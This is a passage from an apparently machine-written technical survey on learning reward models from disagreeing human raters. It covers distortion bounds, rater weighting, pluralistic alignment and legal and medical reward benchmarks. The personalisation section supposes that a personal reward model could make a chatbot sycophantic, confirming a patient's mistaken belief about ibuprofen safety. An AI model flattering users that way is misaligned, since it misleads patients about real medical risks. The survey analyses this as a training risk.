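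A developer who splits rankings into pairs should therefore record which ranking and which rater each pair came from. Giving some raters overlapping pairs from the same question is also worthwhile. Neither step measures how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another. Response times may help, since Halpern and colleagues cite work suggesting that they carry information about the strength of a preference. For specialist answers, though, a long delay may only mean that a pharmacist was looking up a dose.

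Rankings also won't distinguish a lasting preference from a random choice between equally good answers. That still takes repeated pairs and a tie option.

### How much benefit the votes can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the damage with a quantity called *distortion*:

$$\text{distortion} = \text{largest possible value of } \frac{\text{best achievable average benefit}}{\text{average benefit of the trained model's answers}}$$

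"Largest possible" means the calculation uses the population for which the method does worst. A distortion of 2 means users always get at least half the benefit they could have had.

Each user's benefit from an answer lies between 0 and 1. Users choose between answers according to their own Bradley–Terry model, so someone who gets $u_A$ from one answer and $u_B$ from another prefers the first with probability $\sigma(\beta(u_A - u_B))$. Here β measures how reliably people notice differences in benefit. If someone picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time, β is about 4.6.

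When each user supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

once there are many possible answers. At a β of 4.6 this is 2.34, so in the worst case users get about 43% of the achievable benefit.

This happens because votes underweight large benefits. At this β, a benefit of 0.1 raises the chance that a user votes for an answer from 50% to 61%, while a benefit of 1 raises it only to 99%. Suppose about 19% of users gain 1 from one particular answer and nothing from any other, while the remaining 81% gain 0.1 from every answer except that one. The special answer is worth 0.19 on average and each of the others 0.08, but every comparison comes out 50–50, so a developer could find the special answer only by luck.

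*Nash learning from human feedback*, which trains on the win rates themselves instead of a single score, achieves this best possible guarantee. RLHF has worse ones:

| Situation | RLHF, at β of 4.6 | Nash learning, at β of 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| No limit on how far training moves the model | More than 2.34, at most 5.5 | 2.34 |
| A KL limit, and comparisons of answers that the model rarely writes | No fixed guarantee; the worst case grows exponentially with β | 2.34 |
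| A KL limit, and pairs whose two answers are not drawn independently | No upper limit | 2.34 |

The middle row shows a realistic mistake. Suppose most comparisons set one of the answering model's own answers, X or Y, against an answer from a much stronger model. Suppose also that 96% of users gain 1 from the stronger model's answer, 0.2 from X and nothing from Y, while the other 4% gain 1 from Y and nothing from the other two. Y beats the stronger model's answer 4.9% of the time and X beats it 4.4% of the time, so the reward model scores Y above X. But X is worth 0.19 on average and Y only 0.04, and 69% of users would choose X over Y if shown both. If the KL penalty keeps the answering model from learning to write the stronger model's answer, training will push it towards Y.

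*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, traces the exponential loss to this mismatch. They studied RLHF with a cap on extreme rewards. When the compared answers have the same distribution as the reference model's, its distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible, though that factor could still be large enough to matter. With a mismatch, the distortion in a typical case grows roughly in proportion to β and to the logarithm of the mismatch. This is a further reason to have the answering model write many of the candidates.

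Distortion measures the worst case across all possible populations, so a figure of 5.5 doesn't mean that a hospital's pharmacists will lose four-fifths of the available benefit, or even that Nash learning would do better on their data. In the example with the direct, hedged and referral answers, Nash learning would choose A, because it beats both of the others. If the benefits are evenly spaced, A is a slightly worse choice than B, which RLHF chooses.

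The measure also doesn't show how the benefit is shared. A method could have a distortion of 1, the best possible, and still give dangerous answers to a small group of patients if everyone else gained enough. Gölz and colleagues acknowledge that high average benefit isn't sufficient. They also analyse one question at a time, so their bounds leave out the errors that a reward model makes on questions it hasn't seen.

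### Raters who misreport their preferences

Under the Borda count, some voters can get a result they prefer by lying about their rankings. In the example, the hedged answer (B) wins if all the raters are honest. The raters who want the direct answer (A) can change this by pretending to prefer the referral (C) to the hedged answer. If they all rank the three A, C, B, the Borda counts become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, and A wins.

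A wins once more than 20% of all raters lie, which is just over a third of A's supporters. But if all of A's supporters lie, the reward model learns to score a bare referral above a hedged answer, although every rater truly prefers the hedged answer. On questions where the answering model rarely writes a direct answer, training would then push it towards bare referrals.

Siththaranjan and colleagues derive this incentive from voting theory and don't report finding it in real data. A paid pharmacist who compares unlabelled answers has little to gain from such a scheme, and would need to know roughly how other raters were voting to carry it out. The risk is greater when raters have a stake in the outcome and can coordinate. For example, two hospital departments might disagree about how often a chatbot should refer patients to them, or a company's staff might rate answers that mention its products.

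When raters report how strongly they prefer an answer, or give each answer a rating, they can also gain influence by exaggerating. Under the scaled loss, a rater who always chooses "much better" has up to three times the influence of a more moderate colleague.

Repeating pairs won't catch a rater who lies consistently, and questions with known answers only catch lies about facts. A developer can still measure how much a group of raters affects the reward model by retraining it without that group's rankings and checking which answers move up or down. If one department's rankings decide whether the system refers patients to that department, people outside the department should review those rankings.

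## Choosing how to handle disagreement

A remedy for one cause of disagreement can do harm when the cause is different. Giving less weight to a careless rater improves the data, but giving less weight to a psychiatrist with firm views on disclaimers only removes those views from the data.

### Missing information

If pharmacists disagree because they are picturing different patients, the simplest remedy is to describe the patient in the question. A developer could write two versions of the warfarin question, one for a patient with a healthy liver and one for a patient with cirrhosis, and collect new rankings for each. The pharmacists may then agree to rank a direct answer first for the healthy liver and a referral first for cirrhosis, and the reward model can learn that the ranking depends on the patient's liver health.

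Singh and colleagues apply the same idea to clinicians who override software. Suppose a clinician rejects a recommendation because the patient has admitted to not taking a prescribed medicine, and the record doesn't mention this. They would add that fact to the description of the patient and leave the reward unchanged. They would also add any local protocol to the input, and discard overrides made only because the clinician was short of time.

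The extra fact has to be available when the system is in use, but a public chatbot usually has no access to a patient's liver tests. Some candidate answers should therefore ask about the liver, so that raters can reward asking. The evidence that adding context reduces disagreement is indirect, because Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement on questions that left out context but did not add the context and ask the same physicians again.

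### Different weights on the same qualities

Two raters can agree that one answer is more complete and the other more concise, and still rank them differently. A developer can avoid this conflict by asking raters to judge each quality separately, then deciding how much each quality counts.

The 2023 paper *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* is the classic example for long answers. Wu, Hu and colleagues had a small language model, T5-large, answer factual questions from supplied passages. Workers then marked irrelevant or repetitive phrases, sentences that the passages did not support, and missing information. Each type of fault had its own reward model. The relevance and factuality models gave +1 to every phrase or sentence they judged sound and −1 to every faulty one, while the completeness model gave the whole answer a single score. Leaving aside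 the KL penalty, the total reward was

$$R = 0.3 \sum_{\text{phrases}} r_{\text{relevant}} + 0.5 \sum_{\text{sentences}} r_{\text{factual}} + 0.3\, r_{\text{complete}}$$

Marking the faults in one answer took about six minutes, the same as comparing four whole answers. Workers agreed more often about particular faults than about which answer was better overall, and this made the reward models easier to train. The completeness model ordered 70.9% of its test pairs correctly, while a reward model trained on overall preferences was correct on 57.2% of a separate set of pairs.

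The separate rewards also produced more complete answers. On 200 test questions, workers judged these answers more complete than those from the model trained on overall preferences in 19.5% of cases and less complete in 9.5%. Workers preferred them overall in 30.5% of cases and preferred the other model's answers in 24.5%, with the rest tied, but this smaller gap could be chance.

When the researchers varied only the weight on relevance, the model's style changed, as the table shows. The reward models themselves scored the phrases and sentences.

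| Weight on relevance | Length compared with the middle setting | Phrases judged relevant | Sentences judged factual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 63.7% | 76.0% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 51.3% | 81.6% |
| 0.2 | 111% | 42.5% | 86.0% |

The model copied long stretches of the passages when it had no relevance reward. Without a factuality reward, it answered directly, ignored the passages and made up many more things.

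Adding the rewards together is risky in medicine. A true sentence adds 0.5 and a false one subtracts 0.5, so an answer can offset a dangerous error by including one more true sentence. Rejecting any answer with a serious factual error, and using the weights only for the other qualities, would be safer. The method also needs new fault categories for each field, and someone must still choose the weights. T5-large is very weak by current standards, although *Merge and Guide* (2025) still used the three reward models to test a newer method.

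### Unequal competence

When some raters know the subject better than others, their choices should count for more. Singh and colleagues build this into the Bradley–Terry model. If the software recommends $r$ and a clinician might do $a$ instead, the chance that the clinician prefers $a$ is

$$P(a \succ r) = \sigma\big(\beta\,(R_a - R_r)\big), \qquad \beta = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \kappa$$

where $R$ is the reward and κ is the clinician's estimated skill in that area of medicine, from 0 to 1. When β is small, the clinician's choice is close to a coin toss and says little about the reward.

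Training alternates between two steps. The first holds the reward model fixed and estimates each clinician's skill from how well the reward model predicts their choices. The second holds the skill estimates fixed and refits the reward model, multiplying the loss for each choice by that clinician's β.

In the heart-failure example, suppose the 35 clinicians who decline to start the recommended drug have a κ of 0.2 and the 15 who accept it have a κ of 0.9. Since β multiplies both the score gap and the loss, each choice initially pulls on the scores in proportion to β²:

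| $\beta_0$ | $\beta_1$ | Total pull towards the drug | Total pull against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 15.0 | 35.0 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 13.8 | 16.2 |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 12.7 | 4.5 |

The correction rescues the drug only in the last row, where skill has a strong effect on β. There are no published data on what the two constants should be, because Singh and colleagues have not yet tested the method on real overrides. They work for the company Altitude and developed the proposal during a live project with clinicians. They say validation is under way.

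The method is also partly circular. If training starts with equal weights, the first reward model will favour the choices of the 35, and the experienced clinicians will then look unskilled because the model predicts their choices badly. Singh and colleagues recognise this and propose checking the finished model against patients' outcomes. This check is also difficult, since clinicians may refer sicker patients more often. Singh and colleagues also warn that the weighting will amplify any bad habit that the skilled clinicians share. Once the software stops recommending a drug, clinicians have no chance to accept it, so the mistake may never be noticed.

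Testing raters on questions with known answers avoids the circularity. Another option is to predict reliability from facts about the rater. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) does this by fitting the reward and the reliability together, and reports applying the method to real language-model data. The model assumes that raters differ only in reliability, so it would treat a rater with different values as unreliable. The paper's examples of relevant facts include age and gender, and a hospital could hardly justify discounting a pharmacist's rankings because of either.

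### What one shared model can achieve when values differ

When competent, well-informed raters want different things, no single ranking is correct. A developer who will deploy one model for everyone has to decide how to combine the raters' preferences.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues conclude that the natural target is the average reward across groups of users. Adding a constant to all of one group's rewards doesn't change the choices those rewards predict, so a sensible rule for combining groups should give the same result with or without the constant. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' rewards meet this requirement.

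Their result rules out the popular alternative of choosing the answer that is best for the worst-off group. Suppose one group scores a direct answer 4 and a referral 2, and another scores them 1 and 2. The lowest score is 1 for the direct answer and 2 for the referral, so the referral wins. Adding 5 to both of the second group's scores would not change its members' choices, but the lowest scores would become 4 for the direct answer and 2 for the referral, so the direct answer would win. The direct answer has the higher average in both cases.

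Protecting the worst-off group is a reasonable aim, especially if that group faces the most harm, but it requires data beyond comparisons, such as ratings of harm on a scale that means the same thing to every group. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) describes an earlier method with this aim, which trains a compromise model because one reward cannot fit everyone.

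The average can't be learned from anonymous votes alone. Shirali and colleagues show that knowing which two comparisons came from the same rater is enough for a partial correction. If every group labels every pair, a version of direct preference optimisation can learn the average exactly, but only from the pairs on which all the groups agree.

The average score gap between two answers can be calculated from only the cases where all groups agree. Suppose three groups choose answer A over B with probabilities of 90%, 60% and 20%, which correspond to score gaps of 2.20, 0.41 and −1.39. All three choose A 10.8% of the time and all three choose B 3.2% of the time. The logarithm of 10.8/3.2 is 1.22, and a third of that is 0.41, the average of the three gaps. This leaves 86% of the labelled pairs unused. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with more than three groups, no such direct method can use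 the pairs on which groups disagree without losing its guarantee.

As a more practical route, they suggest training a reward model for each group, averaging the scores, and relabeling the data with the result. In a test with three simulated groups that preferred long, short and medium-length text, a standard reward model agreed with the true average on 89.6% of test pairs, while one trained on unanimous labels agreed on 93.9%.

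Giving every user equal weight is a choice, and Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more. In *Participatory-informed preference optimization (PiPrO)*, Templin, Song and colleagues (2026) instead let training set the balance between physicians and the community. Their system predicts clinical outcomes, and they tested it only in simulation. The weight moved towards physicians when community feedback became noisier, and towards the community when physicians' feedback became more biased. This is a sensible way to weigh evidence, but feedback quality doesn't determine how much say patients should have over the risks they take.

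### Penalising answers that divide raters

*Distributional preference learning*, the method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, needs no information about the raters. The reward model predicts a range of possible scores for each answer instead of a single score. In the simpler version it predicts a mean $m$ and a spread $s$, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{m_A - m_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

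where Φ turns a number into a probability using the bell curve. The other version gives a probability to each of several fixed scores.

The developer then ranks answers by a low point in each answer's range of scores, such as the 1st percentile, which penalises answers that some raters might strongly dislike. Suppose a direct answer has a mean of 1.5 and a spread of 1.0, and a hedged answer has a mean of 1.2 and a spread of 0.4. The model predicts that 61% of raters prefer the direct answer. But the direct answer's 1st percentile is −0.83, compared with 0.27 for the hedged answer, so the hedged answer ranks higher.

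Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness labels:

| Reward model | Harmful response scored higher than the safe one | More helpful response scored higher on harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by mean | 30.5% | 68.4% |
| Mean and spread, ranked by 1st percentile | 20.3% | 66.4% |
| Fixed scores, ranked by mean | 32.1% | 66.2% |
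| Fixed scores, ranked by 1st percentile | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The improvement came entirely from using the low percentile, not from predicting a range. The researchers tested the reward models only on existing responses and did not use them to train a chatbot. Researchers can also use the predicted ranges to check whether a dataset mixes standards. Differences between the answers' mean scores explained 53% of the variation when the labels mixed helpfulness and harmlessness, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone.

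Shirali and colleagues prove that standard estimation methods cannot reliably recover from anonymous comparisons how much people's reward differences vary, so the predicted spread depends partly on the assumed shape of the range. It may also reflect raters' mistakes and near-ties, not only their values. Penalising the spread makes sense when a few pharmacists may have noticed a danger that the others missed, but when the pharmacists merely disagree about tone, the penalty will favour bland answers.

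### Choosing the answer that no alternative can beat

Nash learning looks for an answer, or a random mixture of answers, that no alternative would beat in a vote. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers as A > B > C, B > C > A, and C > A > B. Then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. If the system always gives the same answer, two-thirds of the raters would prefer a particular alternative. The Nash solution is to give each answer a third of the time.

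The method needs only ordinary comparisons and has the strong worst-case guarantee that Gölz and colleagues proved. But it can neglect minorities, because an answer that 51% of raters prefer to every alternative is always chosen. Choosing randomly among answers is also awkward in a specialist system. Random differences in wording are harmless, but two patients with the same condition should not get different treatment advice by chance.

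### Training several reward models

Another approach, described by Halpern and colleagues, keeps different views apart by training a separate reward model for each segment of the population. If the developer doesn't know the segments, a *mixture model* can estimate them. The procedure starts with a guess at each rater's group. It then fits a reward model to each group, reassigns raters to the reward models that best predict their choices, and repeats these two steps. This needs several linked comparisons from each rater, or rankings of three or more answers.

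Shirali and colleagues caution that one such method, which also trains an answering model for each group, is complex and lacks guarantees. With few experts, a group may be one person, as with the three psychiatrists, and small groups leave little data for each reward model. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) considers how to divide a limited feedback budget between kinds of user when some have higher priority.

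A set of reward models can also represent disagreement without identifying anyone. The method in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) trains a small set of reward models and gives each a weight. For every pair of answers A and B, the combined weight of the models that score A higher should match the share of raters who prefer A. In the sore-back example, a model with the majority's ranking and a weight of 0.6, combined with a model with the minority's ranking and a weight of 0.4, would match the split in every vote exactly, which no single reward model could do.

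The researchers train the first model on the vote shares. They train each later model mainly on the pairs that the existing set gets most wrong, then recalculate the weights. They prove that the number of models needed depends on the desired accuracy, not on the number of raters. The data must include several votes on each pair.

On four public datasets, sets of two to four reward models matched the votes on new questions better than any single model that gives one answer in each pair a 100% probability. Such a model is fairly easy to beat, because on a 60–40 split it is wrong by at least 40 percentage points, while an ordinary reward model can predict 60%. One of the datasets also used scores from models instead of human votes. The stronger argument for keeping several reward models is that each can be used to train an answering model with a consistent point of view.

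These points of view may not belong to any real group, because many different populations can produce the same votes. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues suggest showing users several answers, merging them, picking the model that suits the user's stated preference, or picking a model at random in proportion to its weight. When there are two accepted treatments, showing both with the reasons for each seems most useful. The researchers note that a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer on highly contested questions.

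### Guarantees for known groups

A method that works well on average can still serve some groups badly. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) extends Gölz and colleagues' worst-case guarantee to every group on a list at once. The groups may overlap, so one user could be a nurse, over 60 and a parent. Ten overlapping groups can produce up to 1,024 combinations, far too many to train a separate model for each.

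Their algorithm keeps one mixture of answers for each group and gives each user a blend of the mixtures for the groups they belong to. Each comparison a user makes updates the mixtures for all their groups. With enough data, no fixed mixture of answers would be much more popular within any group than what its members receive. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the limit on departures from the reference model allows it, the group gets almost all the achievable benefit. Precision depends on the number of comparisons from each group, so reaching the same precision for a group that makes up 5% of users takes about 20 times as many comparisons in total as for the whole population.

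Brodkey and colleagues tested the algorithm on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, using six overlapping groups. They also had Claude Haiku 4.5 play sixteen personas and rate six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?" The table gives the distortion for the worst-served group. A distortion of 1 matches the best fixed mixture for that group, and higher values are worse.

| Method | Coffee | Answers about the sky |
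|---|---|---|
| Group-based algorithm | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Equal chance of every option, with no training | 1.12 | 1.74 |

On the coffee data, Nash learning improved the overall average at the expense of some groups, and the worst-served group did better with no training. Both tests used a handful of fixed options for a single question, so they don't show whether the method can train a language model that writes new answers. The system also needs data on which groups each user belongs to, both in training and in use. A hospital chatbot may have a record that a user is a nurse, but a public one often won't.

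### Learning one person's preferences from a few choices

A system that doesn't know which groups a user belongs to might still learn from the user's own choices. Fitting a separate reward model to each person would take far too much data. Halpern and colleagues explain that many methods therefore learn a small set of common preference patterns from everyone, then use a few of a new person's choices to estimate how that person combines them.

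Sun and colleagues instead include a person's past choices in the reward model's input, so that it can predict the person's next choice without further training. They prove that a simplified network given only choices will mispredict some people whose preferences differ from those in its training data, even with unlimited examples. This happens because a choice shows which option a person prefers but not by how much.

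Response times can supply the missing information, since people tend to decide faster when their preference is strong. In the standard model of decision-making that they use,

$$\text{reward difference} = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{\text{average choice}}{\text{average response time}}$$

where a choice counts as +1 or −1. They tested the idea on 42 people choosing between pairs of foods. Given 16 choices from a new kind of person, a small language model predicted further choices with 63.1% accuracy, or 70.5% when it also had the response times. With only four choices, the figures were 58.1% and 60.5%.

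Response times would be harder to interpret for medical answers, and even in the best result here, nearly three in ten predictions are wrong. That error rate is too high for predicting how much medical risk someone will accept, though it might be acceptable for predicting whether they like bullet points.

### The argument over personalisation

Personalisation is easiest to justify for how an answer is presented. One of the surgeons who judged CLR-voyance wanted exhaustive answers, while one of the family physicians wanted the conclusion first. A shared model cannot satisfy both, although both could receive the same medical content. Personalisation can also accommodate differences in values. Two patients with the same back pain may reasonably disagree about whether stronger relief is worth a higher risk of side effects.

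A drug dose, by contrast, should depend on the patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, which the question should include, rather than on whether the patient or a rater likes bold advice. Shirali and colleagues similarly say that a shared model may be preferable where truth or safety matters more than individual preference. Personalisation could also make sycophancy worse. If a patient keeps choosing answers that agree with them, a personal reward model may learn to favour answers that confirm their belief that food makes ibuprofen safe.

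However, a shared model can also go wrong by averaging experts' scores. Suppose experts are split between two sound dosing schedules, one large daily dose or two smaller ones. Half of them score the first schedule 4 and the second 0, and the other half do the reverse, so each schedule averages 2. An answer that mixes the two schedules gets 2.5 from everyone because it is clear and sounds balanced. The mixed answer therefore has the highest average, although no expert would prescribe it.

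The Borda count adds to the problem because it tends to favour broadly acceptable answers. In an example from Shirali and colleagues, it ranks medium-length summaries first, although long and short ones tie for the highest average reward. Choosing a medium-length summary does little harm, but recommending a compromise between two treatments might harm a patient.

The objection to averaging supports keeping expert positions separate, but it doesn't justify letting each user's taste pick the treatment. A specialist system can divide the work:

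- **Facts and safety are the same for everyone.** Check answers against references and reject any that fail, before any personal score applies.
- **Sound alternatives stay separate.** If experts support two treatments, explain both and say what would favour each. Have experts confirm that each option is complete and safe by itself.
- **Patients state their own values.** Ask directly how they feel about a risk instead of inferring it from which answers they liked.
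- **Presentation can be personal.** Adapt length, tone and technical detail, but keep the warnings.

For the patient on warfarin, every version of the answer would advise against ibuprofen and explain the bleeding risk. A nurse might also get the pharmacology, while a worried patient might get a shorter explanation. None of these papers tests personalisation on medical or legal answers, so a developer should check that changing the style doesn't weaken the warning.

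### Matching the method to the cause

| Cause of disagreement | Method | Data required |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | Add the fact to the question, or reward answers that ask for it | New rankings for each version of the question; the fact itself when the system is in use |
| Different weights on qualities | Separate rewards, with weights set centrally | Labels for each type of fault |
| Unequal competence | Weight raters by skill | Rater codes, and test questions with known answers in each topic |
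| Different values, anonymous raters | Distributional preference learning | Ordinary comparisons |
| Different values, anonymous raters | Nash learning | Ordinary comparisons |
| Different values, anonymous raters | A set of reward models that matches the vote shares | Several votes on each pair |
| Different values, unknown groups | Mixture of reward models | Several linked comparisons per rater, or rankings of three or more answers |
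| Different values, known groups, one shared model | Average of the groups' reward models | Comparisons labelled by group |
| Different values, one group at greater risk | Protect the worst-off group | Comparisons labelled by group, and a common scale of benefit or harm |
| Different values, known groups, answers that can vary | Group-based algorithm | Each user's groups, in training and in use |
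| Individual taste in presentation | Infer a reward from the user's own choices | A dozen or more choices per user, ideally with response times |

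## Adapting a general reward model to a field and testing it

A hospital or law firm rarely needs to train a reward model from scratch. General reward models, trained on comparisons across many topics, are free to download, and the cheapest option is to use one unchanged. A developer can also prompt a strong language model to judge answers, which requires no training but costs much more per answer, or fine-tune a model on comparisons from the field. With any of these options, the developer can add material to the model's input, such as a reference answer or the documents that a good answer should be based on, without changing the model itself.

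### How the options compare in law

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LEGALREWARDBENCH*, tested all of these on Chinese legal work. Their benchmark, from October 2026, has 1,331 pairs of answers at five levels: knowledge (such as reciting a statute), understanding (extracting a timeline from a case file), analysis (identifying the disputed issue), decision (predicting a sentence) and writing (drafting an indictment). About 30 language models wrote the answers. Annotators from the legal field turned each question's reference answer into a rubric, and a rule or a language model scored the answers against it. These are some of the results:

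| Judge | How it works | Pairs judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Prompted | 86.85% |
| GPT-5.5 | Prompted | 83.66% |
| Qwen3-Nemotron-8B-BRRM | Fine-tuned to write a judgement | 78.25% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | Fine-tuned to give a score | 78.14% |
| Qwen3-8B | Prompted | 75.69% |
| LegalOne-8B, a legal model | Prompted | 74.68% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | Fine-tuned to give a score | 70.85% |
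| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Prompted | 67.36% |

Huang and colleagues conclude that strong general language models are currently the most robust legal judges, and that fine-tuned reward models transfer less reliably to law. Much of the gap probably comes from model size. The two Skywork models, built on Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, each scored two to four points higher than its starting model did when prompted. Training on general preferences therefore helped a little, but not enough for an 8-billion-parameter model to match Claude as a judge. LegalOne-8B was strong on legal knowledge (83.50%) but barely better than chance on writing (54.84%), so knowing the law and judging a legal document seem to be different abilities.

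The labels are uncertain even after filtering. The researchers kept a pair only if the preferred answer scored at least 10% higher than the other and ranked in the top half, and a human annotator agreed with the automatic choice. When people judged 5% of the pairs again without seeing the earlier labels, they agreed with each other 79.2% of the time and with the automatic label 79.9% of the time. A score well above 80% may therefore partly measure agreement with one particular way of labelling.

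This selection also makes the benchmark easier than real work, because it removes close calls and any pair on which the annotator and the automatic scorer differed. The preferred answers were a third longer on average, and 88% longer at the decision level, so a judge biased toward longer answers would get part of its score from that bias. A firm that tests the same judges on its own unselected pairs should expect lower scores.

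### Giving the judge a reference answer

The largest consistent gain came from showing the judge the reference answer along with the two candidates:

| Judge | Without the reference answer | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.85% | 91.81% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.54% | 88.73% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.84% | 86.14% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 80.65% | 83.43% |
| GPT-4o | 74.61% | 79.30% |

Qwen3-14B, which a firm could run on its own computers, did nearly as well with a reference answer as Claude did without one. Reference answers helped most on questions that have a definite answer. They raised GPT-5.2's score on decisions from 78.89% to 93.92%. But they made Kimi-K2.5 and GPT-4o worse at judging writing, perhaps because a good indictment can look quite different from the reference.

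Some of this gain comes from how the test was made. The annotators wrote the rubrics from the same reference answers, so a judge given the reference has some of the information that determined the label. But Gunjal and colleagues' medical model also improved when its judge had a reference answer, and physicians wrote the criteria for that test independently. Other aids helped much less. Asking the judge to write its own rubric first changed four of the five scores by at most a little over a point and lowered Kimi-K2.5's by almost nine. Letting the judge reason before answering usually added less than two points.

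A reward model can use reference answers during training, because the developer picks the questions. *An evidence-guided reinforcement learning method to improve psychiatric reasoning* (2026) describes ClinRM, a psychiatric reward model that operates only during training and receives the question, the answer options, the reference answer and the answering model's reasoning. A patient's new question has no reference answer, so if a reward model has to choose between answers while the patient waits, retrieved documents are the nearest substitute.

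### What training on field data adds

Huang and colleagues also trained their own legal reward models. They collected about 39,000 preference pairs, 33,000 from judicial exam questions and 6,000 from an existing legal dataset. For each question, they sampled six answers from two models, had GPT-5.2 score them against the reference answer, and paired the best with the worst. They then trained two kinds of reward model. One produced a score and was trained with the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the other generated a written judgement.

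| Method | Starting from Qwen3-8B | Starting from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no training | 75.69% | 65.78% |
| Prompted, with the reference answer | 82.26% | 71.11% |
| Score, 6,000 pairs | 68.44% | 73.03% |
| Score, 39,000 pairs | 72.95% | 72.58% |
| Written judgement, 6,000 pairs | 76.15% | 63.82% |
| Written judgement, 39,000 pairs | 78.96% | 70.81% |

The older Qwen2.5-7B gained about seven points when trained to output a score, with little difference between using 6,000 pairs and 39,000. Qwen3-8B lost three to seven points from the same training. It can reason before it judges, but not when it outputs only a score. Training it to write judgements helped by at most three points, half of what the reference answer added without any training.

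These results are discouraging for anyone planning to buy legal preference data, but the researchers started from plain language models, not from a reward model that could already rank answers well. The Skywork model, built from the same Qwen3-8B and trained on 26 million general pairs, scored 78.14%, about five points more than the score-only model trained on legal pairs. The experiment doesn't show whether further training on 39,000 legal pairs would improve the Skywork model.

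Results for medical images are similar. For *Med-RewardBench* (2025), Ding, Zhang and colleagues had three general practitioners compare two answers to each of 1,026 questions about medical images, judging accuracy, relevance and four other qualities. OpenAI's o1 agreed with the doctors most often, at 68.86%, where guessing would give 50%. Five models built for medicine scored between 51% and 58%. Current models would probably do better, but specialist training clearly hadn't made those five good judges. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions raised its score from 52.16% to 57.46% by one method and to 54.91% by another. Ding and colleagues call this a substantial improvement, though the gains seem modest. No doctor labelled the training data, and the second method always treated a larger model's answer as the preferred one.

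### RAGferee, where a few thousand pairs were enough

*RAGferee* (Coman, Sorodoc and colleagues, 2025), a study of answers based on retrieved documents, had the opposite result. It built preference pairs from a public collection of search queries with matching documents. Several language models answered each query from the documents, and another model, DeepSeek-V3, checked whether each answer addressed the query and whether the documents supported it. Each pair contained a preferred answer that passed both checks and another that failed at least one. In a tenth of the pairs, the documents lacked the necessary information, and the preferred answer was the one that stated this.

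The researchers fine-tuned four language models on 4,000 of these pairs and tested them on ContextualJudgeBench, a set of 2,000 pairs that covers refusal, faithfulness to the documents, completeness and conciseness. Their best model, with 24 billion parameters, scored 75.2%, and their 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.0%. The best general reward model, a 27-billion-parameter Skywork model trained on 80,000 pairs, scored 59.7%. They also report beating models of 70 billion parameters and more, but that comparison is less direct because those models had to pick the right answer twice, with the order of the answers swapped, which lowers the score for guessing from 50% to 25%.

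Most of the 15.5 points came from two of the benchmark's eight categories:

| Category | General Skywork model | RAGferee model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing when the documents lack the answer | 23.2% | 81.6% |
| Conciseness in answering questions | 43.5% | 76.5% |
| Faithfulness in answering questions | 76.8% | 87.2% |
| Completeness in answering questions | 64.4% | 65.6% |
| Completeness in summaries | 69.7% | 65.3% |

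The general model scored far below chance on the first task, so it had learned the wrong rule. If a patient asks about ibuprofen and warfarin and the search returns only a page on warfarin and diet, such a model would usually score a confident answer above one that admits the page doesn't cover painkillers.

The improvement depended on the documents. When Coman and colleagues left them out of training and stopped using factual support to choose the pairs, the 24-billion-parameter model scored only 56.9%. When they varied the amount of data, 1,000 pairs were enough to outscore every earlier model.

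### Why the two results differ

The most likely explanation is that the models had to learn different things from the two sets of pairs. One set required a single rule: prefer the answer that the documents support, and prefer a refusal if they support none. A model can apply this rule by comparing two texts it is given, and general reward models had been doing the reverse, so a few thousand examples made a large difference. Qwen3-8B, by contrast, already judged three-quarters of the legal pairs correctly. Its remaining mistakes probably came from many separate gaps in legal knowledge and judgement, and a model can learn very little law from a label that only marks one answer as better than another.

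Coman and colleagues' training data also matched the test more closely, because they built their training pairs around faults much like the ones in the benchmark. Most of the legal training pairs came from exam questions, while the legal benchmark also covers tasks such as reading long case files and drafting pleadings.

Law itself doesn't seem to be the obstacle. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) introduced a different benchmark, also called LegalRewardBench, built from 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in the Australian state of Victoria. Each question came with ten passages from a judges' handbook, and in half of the versions the researchers removed the passage that held the answer. Fine-tuning on answer pairs of this kind raised accuracy by up to 25.6 points. Models trained mainly on Victorian criminal law also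 improved by 16.2 points on questions about American housing statutes, which suggests that they learned more about using documents than about Victorian law. The gains depended heavily on how the researchers built the pairs. The best version balanced the lengths of the two answers and mixed legal pairs with general ones.

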